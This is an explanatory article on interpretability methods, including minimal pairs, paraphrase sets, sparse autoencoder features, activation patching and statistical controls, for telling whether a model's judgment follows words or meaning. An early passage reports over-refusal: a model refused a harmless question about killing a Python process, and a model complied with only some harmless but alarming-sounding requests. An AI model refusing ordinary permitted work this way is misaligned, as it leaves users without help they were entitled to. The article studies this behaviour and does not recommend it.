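# Minimal pairs and paraphrases as tests of whether a language model's judgment follows wording or meaning

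## Wording, meaning and the features behind a verdict

Large language models now grade answers, compare the outputs of other models and flag posts that break a platform's rules. A model's judgment of a text is its verdict, and researchers can identify internal features that are active while the model produces one. It is hard to infer the reason for the verdict from these features, because a feature may respond to particular words in the text or to what the text means, and ordinary examples rarely show which. Researchers can test this with minimal pairs (two texts that differ in one controlled respect) and paraphrases (different words, same meaning).

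Suppose a moderation model is asked whether the message "I will kill you tonight" is a threat, and it correctly answers yes. Some feature inside the model is active on this message and inactive on most others. The message contains both the word "kill" and a threat, so the feature could be tracking either. Collecting more threats doesn't help much, because threats often contain words like "kill". A message with the word but no threat ("this hill will kill my knees tonight") or a threat without the word ("you won't live to see the morning") would help distinguish the two possibilities.

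Models sometimes refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a model that judged "How to kill a Python process", a routine question about stopping a program, unsafe and refused to answer. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) still found the problem in Llama-3.1-8B, which complied with only 58% of the harmless but alarming-sounding requests in the XSTest test set when its example responses contained just a refusal statement, and with 81% when they contained just a rationale. A refusal to discuss Python processes looks like a reaction to the word "kill", but the refusal alone doesn't show what inside the model produced it.

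### From text to features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words produced by a program called a tokenizer. The tokenizer used in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) has a special "Caps Lock" token, so the model receives the acronym "NDAG" as that token followed by lower-case letters. "KILL" and "kill" can share a token under such a tokenizer but may have none in common under another.

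The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer in turn reads from this vector and adds to it, and the running vector at each position is called the residual stream. Within the layers, attention heads move information between positions in the text, while multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) process each position separately. The numbers at any stage are called the model's activations. By the later layers, the vector at "tonight" can hold information about the whole message.

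Why not just look at single entries of these vectors, the neurons? The usual answer, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain it, is that a neuron tends to encode many concepts at once. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to get around this. It is a second, separate network that rewrites an activation vector *x* as a much longer list of numbers *f*, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild *x* from that list:

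f = σ(E x + b)

x̂ = D f + c

Here E and D are learned matrices, b and c are learned offsets, σ is a rule that sets most entries to zero, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Each entry of *f* is a feature. Each column of D is one feature's direction, so the reconstruction is a weighted sum of the directions of the few active features. Training minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² while keeping the number of active features low, either through a penalty or through σ itself, and it does not assign a meaning to any feature. For a given training method and number of features, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, note that more sparsity typically makes the reconstruction less accurate. SAEs typically have 16,384 to 262,144 features, according to *DECODE* (2026), and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with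 16 million features on GPT-4.

The rule σ determines which features count as active. Early SAEs used ReLU, which zeroes negative scores and keeps all positive ones, including weak scores for features that aren't really present. TopK keeps the *k* largest scores at a position and zeroes the rest. JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold θ, leaving scores above it unchanged and zeroing those below.

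Suppose three features have scores of 5, 3 and 2.9. TopK with k = 2 keeps the first two. If rewording the text lowers the second score to 2.8, the third feature switches on even though its own score hasn't changed. JumpReLU avoids this competition by giving each feature its own threshold, but a small change can still matter, since a feature with a threshold of 2.85 would switch off if its score dipped from 2.9 to 2.8. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) combines the two rules, limiting the total number of active features across a batch of samples during training and applying a fixed threshold afterwards. Anyone who counts features switching on and off between two wordings needs to know which rule is in use, and ideally to look at the scores as well.

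### Lexical and semantic features

A lexical feature is active when particular words or tokens appear, whatever the text means, while a semantic feature is active when the text has a particular meaning, whatever words express it. Many features fall between these extremes. One feature might be active on the exact token "kill", another on "kill", "kills" and "killed", another on any mention of killing, and another on threats of every sort, including ones that don't mention violence. A feature tied to a word can also depend on context. Gao and colleagues mention one that is active at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop" but not on "stop" in general.

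Position in the network gives a rough hint. Ameisen and colleagues found that features for specific tokens, or for closely related ones, are common in early layers, and that the middle layers hold more abstract ones. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, reached a compatible result for Llama-3.1-8B by comparing the features' weights with the model's token vectors. Features that line up with a coherent group of input tokens were very common in the first layers and became negligible after the first third of the network. (Their vocabulary can mislead. They call a feature "semantic" when its top tokens are mostly spelling variants of one word, which on the scale above is close to the lexical end.)

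*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) offers two criteria for testing more strictly whether a feature tracks meaning, and they transfer easily from reasoning to threats. The first, non-spurious correlation, requires the feature to stay inactive on text that merely contains the associated words. The second, semantic invariance, requires it to stay stable when a paraphrase changes vocabulary and style but keeps the content. A threat feature should therefore be inactive on the Python question and active on "you won't live to see the morning".

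There is also a theoretical reason to expect SAEs to favor lexical features, even when the model represents the meaning. Ma and colleagues model an activation as two parts. The first is a cue that recurs in every example, with size *a* along a single direction. The second is everything that varies between equivalent ways of doing the same thing. It has total size *b*, spread at random over *m* other directions, so each of those directions gets only about b/√m. A standard sparsity penalty of strength λ shrinks every coordinate by λ/2 and sets any coordinate smaller than λ/2 to zero.

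With a = b = 1, m = 100 and λ = 0.4, the cue shrinks from 1 to 0.8 and survives. The other coordinates have a typical size of 0.1, below the cutoff of 0.2, so nearly all of them vanish. The theorem in the paper bounds what is left at about 5% of the varied part's energy (its summed squares), and this bound falls exponentially as *m* grows. Threats take many forms, but a lot of them contain the word "kill", so an SAE might keep that word and lose most of what varies. This argument is stylized because it gives the SAE ideal directions in advance, and it cannot establish how often trained SAEs behave this way. It does mean that one would expect a large difference in activity between threats and non-threats even from a feature that only detects "kill".

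### Why examples and labels don't settle it

The obvious way to find out what a feature responds to is to look at what the texts that activate it most have in common. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) did this for single neurons in BERT, an early language model, using several collections of text. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a question-and-answer website were all questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and were about events, while those from a collection of novels described people pulling things out of pockets and briefcases. On average, a neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns across four collections.

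The control condition is more worrying. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the top-sentence sets for neurons and 82% of the sets for randomly chosen directions, compared with 14% of random groups of sentences. So top examples often share a clear theme even when the direction is random, and that theme partly reflects which texts were in the dataset. The test used neurons rather than SAE features, but people interpret SAE features in much the same way. In the threat case, a feature for the word "kill" and a feature for threats could have nearly identical lists of top examples.

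Automatic labels have the same problem. The basic method, as Peng and colleagues describe it, is to show a language model some texts where a feature's activity is high and some where it is low, and ask what the high ones have in common. A model then marks other texts for that concept, and the label is scored by how well those marks match the feature's actual activity. A label that is far too broad can still score well. For the "don't stop" feature, Gao and colleagues point out that the label "stop" did well under an earlier scoring method, because it covers every case where the feature is active and the method gave little weight to the many cases where the feature is inactive.

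Labels can also err in the opposite direction, by describing a feature that responds to particular words as if it responded to an abstract category. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined a feature of Llama-3.1-8B that GPT-5 had plausibly but wrongly labelled as third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in "-s". A sentence full of such verbs ("checks", "signs", "sends") gave an activation of zero, while a sentence listing made-up film titles with the word "Hates" gave 12.44, about four times the highest value on record for that feature. Even the better label doesn't settle whether "Loathes" in a film title would also activate the feature.

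Nor was this an isolated miss. He and colleagues measured how reliably text written from a label triggers the feature, and GPT-5's labels scored between 19% and 54% across six layers of three models. Their own method, which trains the labelling model on real activations, scored between 27% and 58%. There is no answer key to fall back on either: *DECODE* notes that SAE features have no ground-truth explanations and that different metrics can disagree about the same label. After reviewing 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, class a label that rests only on selected activating examples as weak evidence. The stronger kind needs hard negatives and counterexamples, which for a threat feature means texts like the one about the hill and the knees. (Labels have further trouble when the text changes language.)

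### Turning a verdict into a number

A bare "yes" or "no" hides most of what happens when the wording changes. Before it answers, the model gives every possible next token a raw score, the logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. For a yes/no question the convenient measure is the log-odds:

log [P(yes) / P(no)] = logit(yes) − logit(no)

The two sides are equal because the conversion divides both probabilities by the same total. If P(yes) is 0.99 and P(no) is 0.01, the log-odds are about 4.6. At 0.9 and 0.1, they are about 2.2. The answer is "yes" both times, but a rewrite that lowered the log-odds from 4.6 to 2.2 clearly affected the model. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends this logit difference for experiments on model internals, partly because it can also reveal components that make the answer less likely.

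For ratings, the counterpart is the expected rating, EV = Σ r · P(r), which weights each possible rating *r* by its probability. A model that assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of the ratings 3 and 4 has an expected rating of 3.5, whichever of the two it outputs.

The format of the question has to stay fixed across a comparison, because a researcher who changed the wording and the answer format together could easily attribute a change in the verdict to the wrong one. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave Gemma-3-12B two matching descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake. The model rated their similarity 3 out of 5, but answered "No" to a yes/no question about whether they were similar. The paper traces such mismatches to late components that turn a shared internal judgment into the requested kind of answer.

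### Intervening on the model

To learn whether a feature matters to a verdict, one has to change the feature and measure the effect on the verdict. Ablation removes a contribution, often by setting it to zero. For a single SAE feature, Liu and Deng describe this as subtracting the feature's value times its direction from the activation, then running the rest of the model. The subtraction should leave the SAE's reconstruction error in place. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that replacing the whole activation with the SAE's imperfect reconstruction mixes the effect of the edit with the effect of the reconstruction error.

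Activation patching copies an internal value from one run of a model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations. They then run it on the Colosseum prompt, replace one activation with the saved one, and check how far the output moves from "Rome" toward "Paris". Repeating this for each component shows which ones handle the landmark. Patching changes only what differs between the prompts, whereas zeroing a component would disturb everything it does, including its handling of English.

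A researcher can run the model on "I will kill you tonight" and "I will call you tonight", copy a feature's value from the first run into the second, and see whether the log-odds of "threat" go up. This tests whether the feature is sufficient to restore the verdict. Copying the value from the second run into the first tests whether the feature is necessary. The results can differ, for instance when a second component has the same effect and compensates for the one that was changed.

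A related tool, the attribution graph, maps many features at once. It relies on transcoders, which imitate what an MLP does to its input, whereas SAEs reconstruct activations (*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, 2026). Ameisen and colleagues replaced a model's MLPs with transcoder features. For an 18-layer model, the replacement chose the same next token as the original in about half of the test cases. To build a graph for a given prompt, they added back the remaining error and froze the attention patterns, so that the features' direct effects on each other became simple sums. The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs, and each edge's strength is the source's activity multiplied by a weight. Pruning cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and reduces the explained behaviour by around 20%.

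Such a graph could show whether the model goes directly from "kill" to "yes" or first combines "kill" with "I will" and "you". It doesn't explain why attention moved information where it did, and it describes a single prompt, so each new wording needs its own graph.

### Three separate questions

It helps to separate three questions: whether the verdict changes with the wording, whether the feature changes with the wording, and whether changing the feature changes the verdict. Only the first can be answered without access to the model's internals. The first two require texts that vary wording and meaning independently, which makes four combinations. The third requires intervening on the feature.

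Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. A feature might be active only on "kill" while the verdict holds steady across every paraphrase, because other features respond to "murder" or "end your life". That would be no defect in the feature, since, as Lamsiyah and colleagues put it, "a lexical feature need not survive word substitution". Or a feature might track threats through every rewording and still play no part in the verdict. They make the same point about sentiment, where a feature may predict the sentiment of a text, help steer the model's output, or mediate the model's own decision, and each claim needs a different test. The most misleading case is probably when the feature and the verdict change together. If replacing "kill" with "call" deactivates the feature and flips the verdict, the replaced token may have caused both changes separately, without the feature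 affecting the verdict.

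## Planning the comparisons and their analysis

Four short messages are enough to start separating the word "kill" from the threat:

| | Threat | No threat |
|---|---|---|
| "Kill" present | "I will kill you tonight" | "This workout will kill me" |
| "Kill" absent | "You won't live to see tomorrow" | "This workout is exhausting" |

Most real messages belong in the top left or bottom right cell, where a feature for the word and a feature for the threat have the same value. The two features differ only in the other two cells, so a planned test uses equal numbers of texts in all four cells.

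### The arithmetic of the four cells

Let *a* be the feature's activity on the message with both the word and the threat, *b* its activity on the threat without the word, *c* on the word without the threat, and *d* on the message with neither. Then:

meaning effect = (a + b)/2 − (c + d)/2

wording effect = (a + c)/2 − (b + d)/2

interaction = (a − b) − (c − d)

The meaning effect compares threats with non-threats, and the wording effect compares messages with and without "kill". The interaction is how much more activity "kill" adds in a threat than in a harmless message. Here are four invented features, purely as illustrations:

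| Invented feature | a | b | c | d | Meaning effect | Wording effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly meaning | 4.0 | 3.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Mostly wording | 4.0 | 0.6 | 3.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 3.3 | 0.2 |
| Needs both | 4.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.85 | 1.85 | 3.7 |
| Always on | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The "mostly meaning" feature averages 3.7 on the two threats and 0.7 on the two workout messages, so the meaning effect is 3.0. Adding "kill" raises its activity by 0.6 in a threat and by 0.4 in a workout message. The wording effect is the average of these increases, 0.5, and the interaction is their difference, 0.2. For the "mostly wording" feature, the sizes of the meaning and wording effects are nearly reversed. Someone who tested only the obvious threat and the plainly harmless message couldn't tell the two features apart, because one would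 score 4.0 and 0.5 and the other 4.0 and 0.3.

Averages can be misleading for the feature that responds only when the word and the threat appear together. Its meaning and wording effects are equal, so it can look like a feature that responds a bit to each alone. Real features can behave this way, like the "don't stop" feature that Gao and colleagues found. When the interaction is large, it is better to report all four cells.

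Invariance to paraphrase proves little by itself. An always-on feature passes a paraphrase test because it has the same activity on "I will kill you tonight" and "You won't live to see tomorrow", but it carries no information about threats. Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025) found such features in *Sparse Auto-Encoder Interprets Linguistic Features in Large Language Models*. When they ran varied background sentences through Llama-3.1-8B, 42 features in one layer were frequently active whatever the sentence.

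A message has many tokens, so researchers also need to define "activity on a message", and their choice can change the results considerably. Jing and colleagues used three measures to rank features that they had already linked to simile, metaphor and politeness. The features ranked 29th, 87th and 12th, respectively, by the share of sentences in which they were active at least once; 99th, 92nd and 37th by the number of active tokens; and 1,135th, 1,257th and 115th by activity summed over all tokens. They probably ranked lower by the sum because a few features with very large values dominate it. Researchers should choose a measure before looking at the four cells.

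The same formulas work for the verdict, with the log-odds of "threat" in place of activity. Suppose the log-odds are 4.6, 2.2, 0.4 and −2.0 in the same order (also invented). The meaning effect is 4.2, the wording effect 2.4 and the interaction zero. This model mostly follows meaning, but it still calls the workout message with "kill" a threat, because the word raises the log-odds from −2.0, a fairly clear "no", to 0.4, just above even odds.

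Converted to probabilities, the four values are about 0.99, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.12. On that scale, "kill" adds 0.09 in threats and 0.48 in harmless messages. The difference between these increases is only a ceiling effect, since a probability of 0.90 has little room to rise, but it could be mistaken for a strong interaction.

Comparing the two profiles narrows down what the "mostly wording" feature could explain. Its activity is 0.6 on the threat without "kill" and 0.3 on the message with neither the threat nor the word. That small difference is unlikely to explain why the log-odds rise from −2.0 to 2.2 between the same two messages, so something else in the model probably accounts for most of the rise. The feature could still be responsible for the 2.4 change in log-odds that comes from the word "kill", but only an intervention can show that.

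One set of four messages is not enough, because the messages also differ in incidental ways. In this set, the threats address "you", the other messages are about exercise, and the threat without "kill" contains a negation. Using dozens of sets with different scenes and trigger words will average out most of these incidental differences, but not systematic differences in token count or word frequency, which require matching or regression.

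### What each kind of edit changes

Researchers have several ways to get from one cell to another, and these differ in how much they change at once.

| Edit | Example, starting from "I will kill you tonight" | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym substitution | "I will murder you tonight" | One word | Sentence structure and, nearly, the meaning |
| Token swap | "I will call you tonight" | One word, and often the meaning | Every other word |
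| Paraphrase set | "You won't live to see tomorrow", "Tonight is your last night" | Vocabulary and structure, in several ways | The meaning |
| Full rewrite | A longer message that describes what will happen when the sender arrives | Vocabulary, structure, length and tone | Only the content that matters to the verdict |

If a feature switches off after a synonym substitution, the result is easy to interpret because only one word changed. If it stays on, the test is weak, because a feature for violent vocabulary would also stay on when "murder" replaced another violent word. A feature that stays on through a full rewrite has passed a demanding test, but if it switches off, the cause could be the vocabulary, the length, the tone or a slight change of meaning. Paraphrase sets lie between synonym substitutions and full rewrites, and because they contain several wordings, a single odd one can't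 decide the result.

Token swaps need the most care. Replacing "kill" with "call" removes the word and the threat together, so on its own it repeats the confounded comparison that the four cells were meant to avoid. Swapping words inside a harmless message is more informative. Going from "This workout will kill me" to "This workout will bore me" removes the trigger word while neither version is a threat. (Inserting "kill" into unrelated text works on the same principle.)

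Another edit keeps every word and changes only the order. "I will kill you, not help you" is a threat, and "I will help you, not kill you" is a reassurance. A feature that depends only on which words are present can't distinguish them.

### Shortcuts that earlier test sets exposed

Two influential test sets from 2019 were based on reordering. They came before anyone trained SAEs on language models, and both examined only verdicts. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). They suspected that models used a shortcut, answering "yes" whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. The standard training set, MNLI, rewards this shortcut, with 2,158 examples that support it and 261 that contradict it.

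Their test set, HANS, has 30,000 examples built from templates, covering this shortcut and two narrower versions of it. The shortcut gives the right answer for half of the examples and the wrong answer for the rest. For instance, it wrongly predicts that "The doctor was paid by the actor" implies "The doctor paid the actor", because every word of the second sentence occurs in the first. The nouns in the templates are all plausible subjects and objects of the verbs, so a model can't succeed by ruling out implausible sentences such as "The book read the student".

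Four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, were right almost every time when the shortcut was right. When it was wrong, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, while guessing would have given 50%. An overall score would have been near 50% and looked like guessing, which is a good reason to report each cell separately. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". But McCoy and colleagues point to other work in which the same BERT model did well on subject-verb agreement, a task that requires telling subjects from objects. So the model probably had the relevant information but did not use it to judge these pairs.

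*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) applied the idea to paraphrase detection, with 108,463 pairs of sentences that share nearly all their words, such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" Models could learn little about such differences from existing data. Among roughly 1,000 pairs with identical words in a large collection of Quora questions, only 20% differed in meaning. BERT, trained on the Quora data, scored over 90% on ordinary Quora pairs but 33% on PAWS pairs from the same source. About 31% of those PAWS pairs are real paraphrases, so 33% is close to what a model would get by answering "paraphrase" every time.

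With about 12,000 PAWS pairs added to its training data, BERT reached 85%. A simpler model that ignored word order didn't learn from the same examples, which suggests that BERT improved by using the order. A test built by swapping words also needs pairs that keep the same meaning, because most swaps change it. For the Wikipedia part of the dataset, the researchers added pairs made by translating sentences into German and back, about 95% of which were paraphrases. Without them, a model could have learned that a reordered sentence nearly always means something else.

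*On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Composition in Transformers* (2021) recounts an earlier finding by Yu and Ettinger that models did significantly worse on tests of composition, the way word meanings combine, once word overlap no longer revealed the answer. *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task* (2021) collects paraphrases that share as few words as possible. In the threat example, those would be the threats without "kill".

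Contrast sets, which Matt Gardner and colleagues proposed in 2020, applied the approach to existing benchmarks. People who know a task make small edits to its test examples, usually so that the correct answer changes. Models scored much lower on the edited examples than on the originals, which suggests that some of their original accuracy came from patterns that the edits broke. All these scores come from models available at the time, and newer ones may do much better. The designs are still useful because they can reveal shortcuts that ordinary accuracy scores don't show.

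### One word with several senses

Features can be tested with words that have several senses. This is the reverse of a paraphrase test, because the word stays the same while its meaning changes. For example, "kill" means something different in a threat than in a complaint about exercise.

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, built such a test from 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a target word. In half of the pairs the word has the same sense ("an open space in the jungle" and "the space between his teeth"), and in the other half it has different senses (the gap between the teeth and the space where astronauts walk). For each sentence they recorded which SAE feature was most active at the target word. Ideally the top feature would be the same in same-sense pairs and different in the others.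 For three publicly available SAEs, the share of pairs with the same top feature was:

| Model | Same sense | Different senses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 94% | 62% |
| Pythia 70M | 72% | 68% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 74% | 70% |

For Pythia and Gemma, the top feature was almost as likely to stay the same when the sense changed as when it didn't. Their overall accuracy was 51% and 52%, where guessing gives 50%. GPT-2 small did better, at 66%, but most changes of sense still didn't change its top feature. This looks like strong evidence that the most active feature at a word usually follows the word rather than its sense.

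The test provides weaker evidence about SAEs as a whole because it uses only the single most active feature. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that this feature may be unrelated to the word's sense. An SAE with a strong feature for "kill" and a weaker one for threats would fail, even though it contains the feature a moderator would want. To test a particular feature, one should compare its activation across the two senses, whatever its rank.

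In some cases, the top features did separate a word's senses. The top feature for "space" in the astronaut sentence pushed the model toward words like "shuttle" and "gravity", and the one in the teeth sentence pushed it toward "occupied" and "vacated". In the researchers' own SAEs for GPT-2 small, accuracy rose from 60% to 67% as the number of features grew from 8 to 64 times the size of the activation vector, and then levelled off. Different senses also got different top features more often from about the sixth of the model's twelve layers onward.

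Their check on random features is especially useful for planning. If an SAE's top feature were chosen at random, it would differ between different senses nearly 100% of the time, because the same feature would almost never be chosen twice. It would also differ within nearly every same-sense pair, so accuracy would be 50%. A test that only measures change therefore gives noise a high score, and a test that only measures stability does the same for a feature that is always on. The same objection applies to their finding that SAE features differ more than raw activations do between sentences with different senses. Without same-sense sentences for comparison, one can't tell how much of that difference has to do with meaning.

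When a feature merges several senses, the cause may be how the SAE was trained. In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) found a single feature in GPT-2 large for both "too hot" and "me too". He then trained a new SAE alongside a smaller one that rebuilt each feature's direction from a few shared parts, and penalised the new SAE when its directions were easy to rebuild. The new SAE had separate features for the two uses of "too", and three for uses of "let" that had also shared one. Both SAEs were trained on the same model, so the merging was a property of the first SAE.

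The average score for how well a label describes a feature rose modestly, from 0.230 to 0.248, and only 51.6% of the matched features improved. For "too", the score fell from 0.727 for the merged feature to 0.681 and 0.174 for the two that replaced it. The merged feature was perhaps easier to describe, since "the word too" covers it, so high label scores can favor lexical features.

### LinguaLens and its two kinds of control

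Jing and colleagues used controlled comparisons to look for SAE features in Llama-3.1-8B that match each of many linguistic phenomena. The first version of their work covered 18 phenomena, from vowels and plural nouns to metaphor and politeness. A later version, LinguaLens, covers 145 phenomena in English and Chinese, with 50 sentence pairs for each.

The first version uses two kinds of control sentence. A minimal pair changes only the part that expresses the phenomenon being tested, even if this breaks the grammar, so "The books on the shelf are all about history" becomes "The book on the shelf are all about history". A counterfactual sentence also repairs the grammar ("The book on the shelf is all about history"). Using both is sensible because a feature that reacts to ungrammatical text could look like a plural feature in the minimal pairs. The counterfactuals would reveal this, though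 they change a little more of the sentence.

Two probabilities summarise how well a feature matches its phenomenon. The probability of sufficiency (PS) measures how often the feature is active when the phenomenon is present. The probability of necessity (PN) measures how often it is inactive when the phenomenon is absent. (Neither describes what would happen to the model's output if someone changed the feature.) Their harmonic mean is the Feature Representation Confidence:

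FRC = 2 · PN · PS / (PN + PS)

A harmonic mean is low if either part is low, so a feature that is always active, with a PS of 100% and a PN of 0%, scores zero. For simile, PS and PN were 95.0% and 96.3% on minimal pairs and 86.3% and 91.3% on counterfactuals, which average to an FRC of 92.2%. Metaphor had the lowest score, 81.6%, and the other 16 phenomena scored between 92.4% and 100%.

The meaning of a high score depends on which cells the controls fill, and this varies between phenomena. For possession with "of", as in "The roof of the house", the minimal pair deletes "of", while the counterfactual keeps it in another use ("She is afraid of spiders"). A feature for the token "of" would be active on the spiders sentence, but the feature the researchers found scored 100% on both controls, so it must depend on more than that token.

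The controls for contrast are less informative. Both the minimal pair and the counterfactual ("I wanted to go out, then I grabbed an umbrella") remove the "but" from "I wanted to go out, but it was raining". A feature that detected only "but" and "yet" could do very well on both, so the FRC of 93.3% doesn't show whether the feature is lexical or semantic. In a further check the feature was active on 76 of 80 contrast sentences and on none of the 80 causal, sequential, parallel or conditional ones, but those would normally use other connecting words. The tests lacked sentences with contrast but no marker ("It poured all day. We went out anyway") and sentences with "but" and no contrast ("nothing but trouble").

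The second measure, Feature Intervention Confidence (FIC), concerns the output. The researchers set a feature to 10 to enhance the phenomenon or to zero to remove it, and GPT-4o judged whether the text had changed in the intended direction. Random features from the same layer served as controls. With success rates P for the chosen feature and P₀ for the random ones:

enhancement effect = (P − P₀) / (1 − P₀)

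ablation effect = (P − P₀) / P

FIC is the harmonic mean of these two effects. For politeness, enhancement succeeded in 60% of trials, against 32% for random features, and ablation succeeded in 44%, against 20%. The effects are 0.41 and 0.55, and the FIC is 46.9%. The other four phenomena in the results table scored between 6.9% and 22.9%.

The past-tense feature had an FRC of 100% but an FIC of only 8.3%, so it was an excellent detector that barely influenced the text. Even that small effect is doubtful, since ablation succeeded in 48% of 50 trials against 44% for the controls, a difference of two trials. For simile, ablation did worse than the controls (48% against 52%). The formula replaces this negative effect with half its absolute value, so a feature with a larger effect in the wrong direction would get a higher score. It is safer to report the two effects separately, with their signs.

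### Counting words as well as sentences

The natural way to analyze the texts is to compute the effects within each matched set and then average over sets. Suppose a feature's activity is 4.0, 7.5 and 1.8 on three threats, and 3.4, 6.7 and 1.4 on their paraphrases. If we compared the two groups as wholes, the average drop of 0.6 would be hard to distinguish from the variation between messages, which is several points. Within pairs, the drops are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4, so the effect is easy to see.

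A bootstrap gives an uncertainty interval for such an average. It randomly draws as many sets as the original data contains, with replacement, recomputes the average, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. This method assumes that the sets are independent, but sets that share a trigger word usually aren't. If a feature reacts strongly to "kill" and weakly to "stab", twenty sets with "kill" mostly measure the same reaction to that word.

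With *n* sets, *m* sets per word and a correlation of ρ between sets that share a word, a standard formula gives an effective sample size of about n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent sets. For 200 sets built on ten words, with ρ = 0.5, this is 200 / 10.5, or about 19. Adding new words would raise that number, but writing more sentences with the same ten would hardly change it. The psychologist Herbert Clark made a similar complaint in 1973 about researchers who generalised from the few words in their language experiments to all words.

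Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, planned their materials around this problem. They studied how replacing sparse autoencoder feature values changes a model's choice between "is" and "are" after sentence openings with singular and plural subjects. They divided 280 nouns into 70 "lexical blocks" of four, with no noun in more than one block, and made 32 sentence pairs from each block. They used eight blocks for planning, which left a pool of 1,984 pairs from the other 62. They calculated intervals with the block as the unit, in most comparisons by resampling whole blocks in a bootstrap, so that all the sentences with a given noun were included or left out together.

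Only 252 of the 1,984 pairs survived the checks that followed, which required, among other things, that the model answer both sentences correctly and that their tokens line up. A plan should allow for losses on that scale. Zhang and colleagues also set minimum standards in advance, including at least 20 blocks for every combination of singular and plural nouns and no block with more than 10% of the total weight. They could not give an interval for an older group of sentences because its vocabulary did not divide into suitable blocks, a problem that cannot be fixed after the texts are written.

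If every trigger word appears in every scene, the items can't be divided into independent blocks. One can instead draw words and scenes separately in each round of the bootstrap and keep the combinations that come up. Shared sentence templates also create dependence, and Zhang and colleagues concede that their templates may violate the assumption that blocks are independent.

### Testing thousands of features

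SAEs have so many features that some will fit the expected pattern by chance. Suppose a researcher has ten pairs, each with a threat and a matched harmless message, and looks for features that are more active on the threat in all ten. A feature that is equally likely to be more active on either message passes with probability 1/2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Across 16,384 features, about 16 would pass by chance. This is a worst case, because most features are inactive on both messages of a pair and so fail the test, but a perfect record on ten pairs is still weak evidence that a feature responds to threats.

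The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. Here that is 0.05 / 16,384, or about 0.000003, and a feature would need a perfect record on at least 19 pairs to reach it. When the aim is a shortlist for further study, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is usually more practical. It limits the expected share of false positives among the selected features to, say, 5%, and so misses fewer real ones. With either method, the number of tests has to include every feature screened and every layer and measure of activity tried.

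The features at the top of a ranking tend to be there partly through luck, so their measured effects are too large on average, even after correction. The remedy is to measure the effects again on new texts.

### Showing that something stays the same

Claims about semantic features are often claims that something doesn't change, for instance that a paraphrase leaves a feature's activity the same. A non-significant difference can't support such a claim, because a small or noisy test will usually miss a difference even when there is one.

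Unlike an ordinary significance test, an equivalence test assumes a meaningful change unless the data give evidence against it. The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest change that would still count as "the same". The usual version runs two one-sided tests, one to reject a drop larger than the margin and one to reject a rise larger than it. At the 5% level, this means checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the average change lies entirely within the margin.

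Suppose the margin is 0.5 and the average drop after paraphrasing is 0.3. With a standard error of 0.4, the 90% interval runs from −0.36 to 0.96. The test is inconclusive because the drop is not significantly different from zero but could be nearly 1. With a standard error of 0.1, the interval runs from 0.14 to 0.46. The drop is then statistically significant, but the whole interval lies within the margin, so the original and the paraphrase count as equivalent by the chosen standard.

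The researcher needs a reason for the margin. One option is to set it as a fraction of the feature's meaning effect. For the invented "mostly meaning" feature, whose effect is 3.0, a margin of 0.5 would allow a paraphrase to lose up to a sixth of the difference between threats and non-threats. Choosing the margin after seeing the interval defeats its purpose, and so does taking it from another number in the plan. Zhang and colleagues aimed for intervals no wider than 0.25 logits on either side, which they call "a precision goal, not an equivalence margin". A narrow interval means the researcher measured the change precisely, but they still have to decide how much change is acceptable.

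### Keeping word forms apart

The usual way to check a selected feature is to find it on one half of the data and test it on the other. A random split of the sentences doesn't work here because the word "kill" would appear in both halves, and a feature that detects only that word would do as well on the second half as on the first.

The split between selection and validation sets has to be made by word. A researcher might select features on sets built around "kill", "stab" and "shoot", and validate them on sets built around "strangle" and "poison". All forms of a word ("kill", "kills", "killed", "KILL") belong in the same group, since one feature may cover several of them. On the validation sets, the "kill" feature would be inactive in all four cells, while a threat feature should keep most of its meaning effect.

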